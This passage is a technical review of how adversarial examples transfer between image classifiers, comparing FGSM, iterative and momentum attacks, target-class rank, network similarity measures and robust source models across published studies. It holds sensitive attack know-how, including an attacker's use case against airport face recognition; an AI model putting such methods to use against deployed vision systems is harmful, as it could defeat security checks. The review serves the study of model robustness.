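| Logit loss, repeat | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
| Cross-entropy, original | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Cross-entropy, repeat | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |

The two sets of logit results agree to within two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues do not name the networks they used here, but the close agreement suggests they used the same pair.

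The cross-entropy results differ by 12 to 23 points between the original experiment and the repeat, and the original figures are probably more reliable. In a separate experiment on the same pair of networks, Zeng and colleagues found hit rates of 25.8% with cross-entropy and 51.6% with the logit loss for the lowest-ranked target, almost exactly the original values. The repeated cross-entropy results are also hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' own main test, where cross-entropy hit the dataset's assigned targets 42.7% of the time, far above the 23.7% they report for the 500th rank. The disagreement matters most for second-ranked targets, where cross-entropy did better than the logit loss in the original experiment but worse in the repeat.

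The target class's rank matters more for weaker attacks. Gao and colleagues tested attacks that make a picture's internal representation in the source network resemble that of a picture from the target class. Their best version succeeded 38.0% of the time when the target was the second-ranked class, but only 1.7% when it was the last-ranked. This is a 22-fold drop, compared with a 1.6-fold drop for the logit loss.

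Zeng and colleagues compared random targets with last-ranked targets for sixteen pairs of networks, using 200 steps. With ResNet-50 as the source, switching from random to last-ranked targets lowered the logit attack's targeted success rate, averaged over the receiving networks, from 38.6% to 25.8%. The rate roughly halved with DenseNet-121 or VGG-16 as the source. With Inception-v3, it rose slightly, from 2.1% to 3.0%, but those rates may be too low for the target's rank to make a visible difference.

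If two networks share a runner-up class, that could explain why attacks hit second-ranked targets on both. It can't explain the 52.8% hit rate for last-ranked targets, because the receiving network is very unlikely to have ranked those classes highly before the attack. The perturbation must therefore contain something that raises the target's score in both networks.

That evidence may be easier for people to see than the non-robust features described earlier. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the images began to show recognisable parts of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on robust features, which people can also recognise, whereas non-robust features are enough for untargeted transfer. This result is only indirect support, because an attack might use other features when the perturbation has to stay small.

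The perturbation budget also has a large effect. In a separate test with ten fixed target classes, the logit attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with a hit rate of 75.9% at a budget of 16/255 and 44.5% at 8/255.

### Some target classes are much harder to reach

Averages by rank hide differences between individual classes. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) report hit rates for five target classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, as the source model. For each target, they computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every picture, with an L-infinity budget of 32/255. This method differs from FGM, PGD and MIM. Each figure below is an average over several receiving networks of the same family.

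| Target class | ResNets | VGG networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 93.1% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 95.2% |
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on colours or other broad features that are hard to imitate with a small perturbation. That may be why "road" was so hard to reach on the ResNets. But it was easy to reach on the vision transformers, so its difficulty depends on the receiving network as well as the class. The version of CLIP they used is also a vision transformer, which may have helped.

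An attack may also hit its target less often when many other classes resemble it. Averaged over seven families of ImageNet networks, the attack made "Labrador retriever" the top prediction for 23.0% of pictures and put it among the top five for 63.4%. For "sombrero", the figures were 69.1% and 89.9%. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a perturbation that makes one network predict a Labrador may make another predict a different breed. Xu and colleagues do not report which classes ranked above the target, so this explanation is a guess. On CIFAR-10, where few classes are alike, the average hit rate for five targets was between 90% and 98%.

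Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, tested MIM on different target classes, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their source and receiving networks had no classes in common. The researchers targeted "lizard" to make a receiving network predict "snake", a class the source networks lacked, because the receiving network often labelled clean pictures of lizards "snake".

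Over eleven such pairings, the receiving networks misclassified 25% to 32% of the MIM examples. The hit rate, or how often they predicted the target, varied much more in relative terms. It was 12.3% for "snake" by way of "lizard", 6.2% for "large vehicle" by way of "small vehicle" and 1.1% for "large vehicle" by way of "boat". A second test, with ImageNet networks as sources and scene classifiers as receivers, gave the same pattern. Over twenty targets, the misclassification rate stayed between 53% and 64%, while the hit rate ranged from 0.1% for "hot spring" to 10.2% for "bedchamber".

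### The class of the original picture

Inkawhich and colleagues also examined how success depends on the starting class, using a feature distribution attack instead of MIM. This attack changes the picture until the source networks' internal layers respond as they would to the chosen class. With "snake" as the target, it succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but 32% of clothing pictures, averaged over six receiving networks. With "beetle" as the target, success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi.

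No starting class was best for every target, so how easily a monkey picture can be turned into another class depends on the target. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the variation to interactions between the features of the original picture and those of the target. Part of the variation could arise because the receiving networks already rank "snake" higher for monkeys than for clothes, perhaps because monkeys and snakes both appear among leaves. The attack would then need to raise the target's rank less. Reporting the target's rank on each clean picture would test this.

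### What the choice of targets does to an average

A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the targets. Random targets give an average over easy and hard classes, in a mix that depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a random target has a one in nine chance of being the network's second-ranked class for the clean picture. On ImageNet, the chance is one in 999, and most random targets are far down the ranking. This is why the 71.0% success rate Zhao and colleagues found with the 500th-ranked class as the target is close to the 72.5% they found with assigned targets on what was probably the same pair of networks. A random draw also stops being representative if researchers replace targets that fail. Ozbulak and colleagues drew up to five new targets after failed attacks, which would tend to remove the hardest classes.

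An average hit rate measured with a hand-picked target class applies only to that class. Liu and colleagues chose distant targets, which probably made transfer look rarer than random targets would have. Xu and colleagues used class number 8 as the main target in every dataset, which is "bicycle" in CIFAR-100 and "hen" in ImageNet. There is no sign that they picked these classes for being easy, but the average hit rate on ImageNet was 69.7% for "hen" and would have been a third of that for "Labrador retriever". On CIFAR-100, it was 93.6% for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road".

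Choosing targets by rank keeps the difficulty more even from image to image and lets researchers plot success against rank. The reported success rate can still depend heavily on the rank chosen, since the same cross-entropy attack succeeds 90% of the time with second-ranked targets and 25% with last-ranked ones. Results by rank are also hard to compare across datasets, because the tenth-ranked class is near the top for ImageNet but last for CIFAR-10. Untargeted comparisons, such as Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, avoid these problems but cannot show which classes are hard to reach.

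### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Even an accurately measured average success rate may be of little use to an attacker who has only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom an 80% chance of success is not good enough. They argue that nobody can reliably predict whether a given adversarial example will fool a network without knowing that network's parameters.

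The receiving networks in their main experiments differed from the source only in initial weights, which made prediction easier than it would be in practice. They use "targeted" transfer to mean that both networks give the same wrong class, which Waseda and colleagues call a same mistake. On MNIST, an average example fooled 8% of the 100 receiving networks, and 2% gave the same wrong class as the source. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%, so about 64% of the errors were same mistakes, nearly the same share as Waseda and colleagues found with targeted PGD.

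Katzir and Elovici then trained two CIFAR-10 source networks that differed only in their initial weights, and made matching examples on both with identical attack settings. For same mistakes, the outcome matched across the two sources in 82% of cases. Much of this agreement came from examples that transferred from neither source, and without those it fell to 14%. Some of that drop comes from the filter itself, which removes only cases where the sources agreed. Even so, testing an example on one's own copy of a network is evidently a poor guide to what another copy will do.

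On MNIST, an adversarial example's success rate against random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, only weakly predicted its success rate against neural networks (the correlation was 0.24). The examples fooled an average of 74% of random forests and 8% of neural networks.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat to real systems when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. Their evidence is weaker for attacks that go well past the source network's boundary, such as the logit attack, because their examples all lay very close to it. An attacker who is free to choose the picture could also pick one that transfers well. Success is still not certain, since Zhao and colleagues' logit attack, with several related source networks and 100 steps, missed its target on 9% to 15% of pictures, depending on the receiving network.

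## One step, many steps and momentum compared

Zhao and colleagues built their targeted attack on MI-FGSM, as many recent attacks do, because momentum makes adversarial examples transfer far better than plain iteration does. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in one setting in their 2026 benchmark. They made untargeted adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. FGSM took one step, while MI-FGSM and the plain iterative method, I-FGSM (PGD without a random start), each took ten steps of 1.6/255. Because these are L-infinity attacks, the figures do not carry over directly to Waseda and colleagues' L2 attacks.

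The table shows the percentage of pictures each network misclassified. The last four networks are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another.

| Network | One step (FGSM) | Plain iteration (I-FGSM) | Momentum (MI-FGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
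| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

Plain iteration fooled the source network on nearly every picture but did worse than a single step (FGSM) on all seven networks the attacks were transferred to. Iteration with momentum fooled the source just as often and beat FGSM on all seven. Its lead was small enough on VGG-16 to be due to chance, but exceeded 8 points on PiT and Swin.

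Wang and colleagues also average each attack's results over 13 networks, five of them defended. The averages are 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but they include ResNet-50 itself. Without it, they fall to 28.7%, 21.7% and 33.1%, and the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM widens from 2.6 points to 7.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, tests other source networks. With ResNet-34 as the source, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, switching from plain iteration (I-FGSM) to momentum (MI-FGSM) raised the error rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception-v3, from 8.6% to 17.4% on a small ViT and from 13.5% to 26.0% on a small Swin. Starting plain iteration from a random point made little difference on these three networks. With three Inception-type networks as joint sources, momentum raised the rate on ResNet-101 from 12.3%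 to 32.2%. These results confirm that momentum transfers better than plain iteration, but the paper gives no transfer results for FGSM, so it doesn't show whether a single step also transfers better.

### Why extra steps can hurt transfer

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing an attack to training a network. The image corresponds to the network being trained, the source networks to the training data, and the receiving networks to the test data. FGSM "underfits" because it assumes that the loss stays linear over the whole step. At 16/255 this assumption often fails, so the attack fails to fool even the source network. When they increased the budget far enough, FGSM's success on the source fell.

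I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it almost always reaches a region where the source model misclassifies the image. But it may also "overfit" to the source model and end in a small region of misclassification, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's decision map but not in the other networks' maps.

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 using one to ten steps and a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM's success on other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

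The number of steps also affects how much the picture changes, because small steps can partly cancel. If each of ten steps moved every pixel up or down by 1.6 levels at random, the root-mean-square change would be only $1.6 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 5$ levels, compared with about 16 for FGSM. Plain iteration falls between these extremes, and part of the reason it transfers poorly may be that it changes the picture less.

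Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum may help by making perturbations longer. The December 2025 results fit this explanation, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. This distance measures how far a set of altered pictures differs from the originals in a network's internal features. But FGSM's perturbation is already about as long as possible under the same L-infinity limit, so length cannot explain why MI-FGSM beats FGSM, and momentum must also find a better direction.

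Dong and colleagues' own evidence about direction is that successive MI-FGSM updates point in more similar directions than successive I-FGSM updates. Much of this similarity is automatic. With a decay factor of 1, each running sum contains all the gradients in the previous sum plus one more. Even if the gradients were all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the sums after $t$ and $t+1$ steps would be

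$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}},$$

which is 0.91 for $t = 5$. The measurement therefore shows that momentum steadies the steps, but not that steadier steps avoid the source's peculiar pockets.

As the decay factor $\mu$ increased from 0 (plain iteration) to 2, the attack's success on the receiving networks peaked near 1. Above 1, the earliest gradients outweigh the later ones, so as $\mu$ grows the attack becomes more like one long step along the first gradient. The attack transferred best at a setting between plain iteration and that single step.

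An attack can be strong on its source network and still transfer well. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack called Maximin Expected Flatness fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of pictures, VGG-16 on 95.3% and ViT on 68.4%. It uses gradients from points around the current picture to find a broad region of high loss instead of a narrow peak. Another network's loss surface will be somewhat different, but a picture in the middle of a broad region is more likely to have high loss there too. The drawback is speed, as an earlier version of this attack took 288 seconds in the December 2025 tests. MI-FGSM took 20.9 seconds and I-FGSM took 20.7, so momentum improves transfer while adding very little time.

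### The original results, and the L2 bound

Dong and colleagues' 2017 study tested the three attacks under both L-infinity and L2 limits. It used four ordinary ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. Each served as the source for attacks on the other three, using 1,000 pictures that every network classified correctly. The iterative attacks took ten steps. The L-infinity limit was 16/255, and the L2 limit allowed a root-mean-square change of the same size, which gives an L2 norm of about 32 for a 299-by-299 picture.

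Averaging their results over the four sources and the 12 pairs of different networks gives these misclassification rates:

| Bound | Tested on | One step | Plain iteration | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Source | 65% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| L-infinity | Other networks | 29% | 24% | 52% |
| L2 | Source | 69% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| L2 | Other networks | 42% | 42% | 68% |

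Momentum transfers much better than the other two methods under both the L-infinity and L2 bounds, which fits Dong and colleagues' description of the two sets of results as similar. But the single step's advantage over plain iteration disappears under the L2 bound. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM for ten of the 12 pairs, while FGM beat its iterative version for only six. FGM still did better in all 12 cases against three adversarially trained networks. For example, FGM examples made on Inception-v3 fooled one of these networks 34.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for plain iteration.

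The 2026 benchmark therefore doesn't show that FGM transfers better than PGD in Waseda and colleagues' experiments. Their PGD also took steps twice as long relative to the budget as Dong and colleagues' plain iteration, so it probably used more of its budget.

No published comparison of FGM, PGD and MIM under an L2 bound appears to cover current architectures such as vision transformers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes L2 versions of the single-step and iterative attacks, but its networks include older designs such as ResNet-56 and Inception-v3. Its method would suit a new comparison because it plots success against the budget, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary budget. In most of its experiments, the iterative attack takes steps of 0.15 times the budget, so ten steps add up to 1.5 times the budget.

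### Targeted versions

Wang and colleagues run targeted attacks for 300 steps, but their targeted tables do not include FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. The closest result is for Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack, which Wang and colleagues run with momentum. The untargeted version, made on four convolutional networks, fooled the four vision transformers on 32% to 68% of pictures, while the targeted version produced the target class on at most 0.9%.

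Dong and colleagues compared targeted versions of the three basic attacks, using six source networks at once and testing on a seventh. They allowed 20 steps and tripled the budget to 48/255. When the seventh network was an ordinary one, FGSM hit the target on at most 0.5% of pictures, I-FGSM on 3% to 9% and MI-FGSM on 11% to 18%. With an L2 budget of matching size, the ranges were 0.4% to 0.7%, 9% to 18% and 17% to 22%, in the same order. Momentum clearly helped here, although it does little for targeted attacks from a single source. When the seventh network was adversarially trained, none of the attacks hit the target on more than 2% of pictures.

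### Ordinary errors in the success rate

The benchmark's success-rate formula does not exclude pictures that the network would have misclassified without an attack, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many there were.

Their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, although the three attacks produce very different error rates on other networks. The network comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), which describes two ImageNet versions. The version trained against perturbations of 2/255 misclassifies 39.1% of unattacked ImageNet pictures and the version trained against 4/255 misclassifies 44.6%, so most of the 40% is probably error that the network would make without an attack.

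The match is not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues do not say which version they used, and their 1,000 pictures may be easier than ImageNet as a whole. *CAAD 2018* (2018) used 1,000 pictures from an attack competition, possibly the same ones, and its seven models had error rates from 1.7% to 22.2% without an attack. Still, the adversarially trained network's error rate was at least 38.4% under every untargeted attack in the benchmark. If its error rate without an attack were much lower than that, some of the weaker attacks would probably have left it below 38.4%.

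If a network has an ordinary error rate of $e$ and an attack's reported success rate is $a$, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turns into errors is

$$\frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

assuming that the attack does not accidentally correct any ordinary errors. With $e = 39.1\%$, the three attacks' rates on the adversarially trained network fall to 1.5%, 1.0% and 2.5%.

Even a small error rate on clean pictures can make two attacks look more alike than they are. If ViT misclassified 5% of the clean pictures, I-FGSM's 7.5% would mean that the attack fooled ViT on 2.6% of the pictures ViT had classified correctly, and MI-FGSM's 14.5% would become 10%. Momentum would then be nearly four times as effective as plain iteration, not twice.

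Studies handle this problem differently. Dong and colleagues used only pictures that all their networks classified correctly. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) counts only examples that the source network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. That excludes attacks that failed on the source, but it can still include pictures that the receiving network would have misclassified without the attack.

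Excluding failures on the source could also change how FGSM compares with the other attacks. In the benchmark, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 492 pictures and VGG-16 on 546, so between 38 and 492 pictures fooled both. FGSM's fooled ratio, as Waseda and colleagues define it, could therefore be between 8% and 100%, ignoring ordinary errors. It is probably above 54.6%, because pictures that are easy to attack on one network tend to be easy to attack on another. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, so its fooled ratio must be 36% or 37%.

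### Equal success, different wrong answers

Even with perfect filtering, a success rate does not show which wrong class a network predicted. In this invented example, both networks classify all 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and two attacks each fool the source network on every picture.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving network unfooled | 600 | 600 |
| Same mistake as the source | 400 | 0 |
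| Different mistake | 0 | 400 |
| Reported success rate | 40% | 40% |

The two attacks would rank equally on a benchmark. But if both had made the source network predict a chosen class every time, attack A would have made the receiving network predict that class 400 times, while attack B would never have done so.

Studies presenting a new attack usually report untargeted success without checking which classes the examples end up in. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* suggests they do this because targeted transfer on ImageNet is so rare.

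The aircraft experiment comes closest to comparing the three attacks by wrong class. Targeted PGD produced a smaller share of same mistakes than FGM or MIM, so plain iteration came last on that measure too. Wang and colleagues have published their code, and rerunning it while saving both networks' predicted labels would give the same counts for more than a hundred attacks.

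## Which kinds of model similarity predict transfer

How well an adversarial example transfers depends on the two networks as well as the attack. Waseda and colleagues found that examples transfer more often between networks with closer decision boundaries, but measuring that distance takes the source network's gradients and many predictions from the target network, which is nearly as much work as trying the attack. Three other kinds of similarity can be checked without an attack: whether the networks share a design, respond to pictures with similar internal activations, or have had similar training against attacks.

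### Shared design

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of whether shared design predicts transfer. They used each of 18 ImageNet networks from seven families as the source for attacks on the other 17, which gives 306 ordered pairs. They chose 1,000 random pictures and left out any that the source misclassified without an attack. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, CW and EAD, a relative of CW that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

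Untargeted I-FGSM examples transferred at close to 100% between networks of different depths within the same family (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet). Transfer between families was often much lower, except that examples made on the two VGG networks fooled nearly every network. Su and colleagues suggest that the later designs developed from VGG's plain stack of convolutional layers. They also point out that an attacker could work out a hidden network's design by checking which family's examples fool it most often.

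These figures come from an L-infinity budget of 0.3, or about 76/255, nearly five times the 16/255 used in most ImageNet studies. The near-100% rates would probably not hold at 16/255. Every pair had the same budget, so its size can't explain why attacks transferred more often within families than between them. The family pattern also appeared at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, with less transfer overall, but it was less clear in Wu and colleagues' tests at 15/255.

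For untargeted attacks, Su and colleagues recorded only whether the receiving network was wrong. For targeted attacks, they counted an attack as successful if the target was among the receiving network's five most probable classes.

### One score for two directions

Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG-16. No symmetric measure of similarity can explain this difference, because it has the same value in both directions, and so does any prediction based on it alone. For example, if examples made on network A fool B 80% of the time and examples made on B fool A 30% of the time, the best single prediction is 55%, which is off by 25 percentage points in each direction.

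A better prediction would add a term for each network's role:

$$T(A \to B) \approx a_A + b_B + c\,s(A,B).$$

Here $T$ is the transfer rate, $a_A$ measures how well A's examples transfer in general, $b_B$ measures how easily B is fooled in general, and $s(A,B)$ is the similarity. Subtracting the rate in the other direction gives

$$T(A \to B) - T(B \to A) \approx (a_A - b_A) - (a_B - b_B),$$

and the similarity has dropped out. In this simple model, the asymmetry depends only on how good each network is as a source and how weak it is as a receiver. Boundary distance is an exception among similarity measures, because it is not symmetric.

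Mistakes on unattacked pictures can also make measured transfer asymmetric. Su and colleagues removed pictures that the source network misclassified, but not those that the receiving network misclassified. NASNet, their most accurate network, classifies 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet. About half or more of the pictures that NASNet classifies correctly would therefore count as successful transfers to that MobileNet without any attack. NASNet may misclassify almost none of the pictures that the MobileNet classifies correctly, so transfer in that direction would get little or no such boost. VGG-16 and Inception-v2 have similar accuracies, 71.5% and 73.9%, so these mistakes are unlikely to explain their asymmetry.

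The same problem probably dominates the results of *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images. The study ran seven untargeted attacks, including FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, with L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Averaged over all attacks, budgets and four datasets, transfer rates were 91.1% to 93.4% between three vision transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between four convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues take the transformer figures as a sign that transformers have similar weaknesses.

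Curl and colleagues' study can't show that adversarial examples transfer better within a model family, because they never tested a convolutional network's examples on a transformer or the reverse. Among convolutional networks, it hardly mattered which network the examples came from. ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5% of the examples from the others, and Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4%. The size of the perturbation hardly mattered either. The average misclassification rate for convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% across a sixteenfold range of budgets. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without any further training on medical pictures. They counted every wrong answer as a success and did not record which wrong class the network chose. Random guessing would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time on the three datasets with one label per picture.

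### Similar internal activations

Two networks with different designs might still represent pictures in similar ways. Their activations can't be compared unit by unit, because the layers have different sizes and unit 7 in one network needn't correspond to unit 7 in another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how similar the pictures' activations are to one another within each network, then compares those similarities between networks.

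Take $n$ pictures and one layer from each network. For the first layer, subtract the average activation, then compute the dot product of the activations for every pair of pictures. This gives an $n \times n$ table $K$, in which a large positive entry means that the layer responds to two pictures in much the same way. The other network's layer gives a table $L$ of the same size. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

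$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose three layers have a single unit each and respond to a cat, a dog and a truck. The first layer gives $(1, 1, -2)$, the second gives $(-10, -10, 20)$ and the third gives $(1, -2, 1)$. CKA between the first two is 1, even though their values differ in sign and size, because both layers give the cat and the dog the same value and the truck a different one. CKA between the first and third is 0.25, because the third gives the cat the same value as the truck.

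CKA may not predict transfer, because it is symmetric and describes responses to ordinary pictures rather than to small perturbations. For the pair of linear classifiers in Waseda and colleagues' supplement, CKA between the outputs works out at about 0.90, but the designed perturbation fools one classifier almost every time and the other only rarely.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested CKA on 20 convolutional networks. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and apparently averaged the results to score the pair. Scores ranged from 0.32, for VGG-11 and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for SqueezeNet and MNASNet, which have different designs but are both small networks meant for mobile devices.

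Averaging over all pairs of layers includes comparisons between early and late layers, so even a network compared with itself would score below 1. A second version of the score compared only layers at similar relative depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families, but it was no better at predicting transfer.

Klause and Bunzel found no simple relation between either score and transfer. The scores correlated somewhat with transfer when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but not when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. No attack gave a consistent correlation across sources. FGSM and PGD examples made on AlexNet produced some of the highest correlation coefficients, but the researchers gave those coefficients little weight because the examples' success rates differed by only 7 percentage points between receiving networks.

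They then used a decision-tree regressor, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests. Its inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. They trained it on 80% of the data and used it to predict the success rates in the rest. The table compares its squared error with that of always predicting the average.

| Attacks | Squared error | Predictions within 1 point |
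|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD, untargeted | 19% higher | 1.3% |
| FGSM and PGD, targeted | 6% higher | 3.9% |
| FGSM alone, untargeted | 126% higher | 3.3% |
| FGSM alone, targeted | 69% lower | 27.6% |
| CW, untargeted | 94% lower | 71.1% |
| CW, targeted | 98% lower | 91.4% |
| Attacks that use no gradients, untargeted | 95% lower | 73.7% |
| Attacks that use no gradients, targeted | 99% lower | 96.1% |

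For FGSM and PGD together, the tree did worse than the plain average. Its good results are for attacks whose success rates barely varied, with averages of 92% to 94% and standard deviations of 3 points. Even there, the similarity score may not have contributed. The number of layers was often enough to identify the receiving network, so the tree could have based its predictions on that network's results in other pairs. Training a tree on the layer counts alone would test this, but Klause and Bunzel don't report one.

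The success rates look odd. CW and DeepFool examples transferred over 90% of the time, although Waseda and colleagues found that they hardly transfer at all. Attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on the networks used to make them, and PGD transferred better with a target (75%) than without one (46%). The paper doesn't define success or state the perturbation budgets. The transfer figures would make more sense as the share of pictures that the receiving network still classified correctly, since the lowest averages belong to weak classifiers (SqueezeNet and AlexNet) and the highest to a strong one (a large RegNet). If this guess is right, the tree was mostly predicting ordinary accuracy. There would still be no clear correlation, because reversing the scale changes only the sign of a coefficient.

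The paper doesn't record which wrong classes the networks predict, so it doesn't show whether networks with similar activations make the same mistakes. It also leaves open whether CKA between particular layers, such as the last ones before the output, would predict transfer better than an average over whole networks.

### A source with slight robustness

Adversarially training a source network changes the adversarial examples made on it more than most design changes do. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted examples on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the length of the L2 perturbations used in training, which was 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 5. They used Zhao and colleagues' logit attack, with 300 steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a different random target.

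The table gives target hit rates for six of the ten receiving networks, all of which had ordinary training.

| Receiving network | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

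Over all ten, the average rises from 35% with the ordinary source model to 63% with the one trained at an L2 budget of 0.1, then falls to 52% at a budget of 1 and further at larger budgets. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, a perturbation of L2 length 0.1 changes each colour value by only about a fifteenth of one level out of 255. That length is roughly a quarter of the distance to GoogLeNet's nearest decision boundary, as estimated in *DeepFool*.

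How robust the source should be depends on the receiving network and the loss. Attacks from the source trained at 1 transferred better to ViT and CLIP, the two transformers in the table, than attacks from the source trained at 0.1. With cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, they transferred better to eight of the ten networks.

Shared design predicted targeted transfer poorly here. ResNet-50 v2 is a revised ResNet-50 and has far more in common with the source than VGG-16 or DenseNet-121 does, but attacks from the ordinary source produced the target class much less often on ResNet-50 v2 than on either of those.

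Similarity in robustness training doesn't explain the results either. The receiving networks had ordinary training, so the ordinary source matched their training better than the slightly robust sources did, but its attacks transferred worse. In the formula above, slight robustness raises $a_A$, the general quality of the source, and not the similarity term.

Springer and colleagues suggest that this happens because a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while two ordinary networks may have few features in common. To test this, they changed each picture so that the source's last internal layer responded as it would to a different, target picture. They then measured how similar the receiving network's activations were for the changed picture and the target. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity was 0.33 with the ordinary source, 0.53 with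 the source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with the source trained at 5. On ViT, it rose from 0.07 to a peak of 0.21, then fell to 0.09. They think very robust networks ignore many of the features that ordinary ones use.

The rise and fall of the cosines matches the hit rates well, but their individual values are hard to interpret. With the ordinary source, the cosine was 0.53 on CLIP and 0.33 on VGG-16, although the attack hit its target 0.4% of the time on CLIP and 40% on VGG-16. Two unrelated pictures may already have a high cosine in CLIP, and Springer and colleagues don't give the value for unaltered pictures.

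Their claim about ordinary networks seems to conflict with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks learn the same non-robust features. The dataset may account for some of the conflict. On CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiments, slight robustness helped less, and the cosines with an ordinary source were already higher on most networks. On VGG-16, for example, the cosine was 0.74 with an ordinary source and 0.75 at its peak.

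### Robust sources and robust receivers

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether matching robustness training affects transfer by varying the training of both networks. It used four small source networks and eight larger receiving networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training used an L-infinity budget of 2/255. The untargeted attack had a budget of 16/255 and combined MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients with gradients averaged over copies of the image ranging from black to normal brightness.

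The table gives the receiving network's accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, so the last column divides the accuracy lost under attack by the clean accuracy.

| Source | Receiver | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
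| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Matched training matters for robust receivers, which lost over three times as much accuracy to attacks from robust sources as to attacks from ordinary ones. Ordinary receivers again lost slightly more accuracy to attacks from robust sources than to those from ordinary sources.

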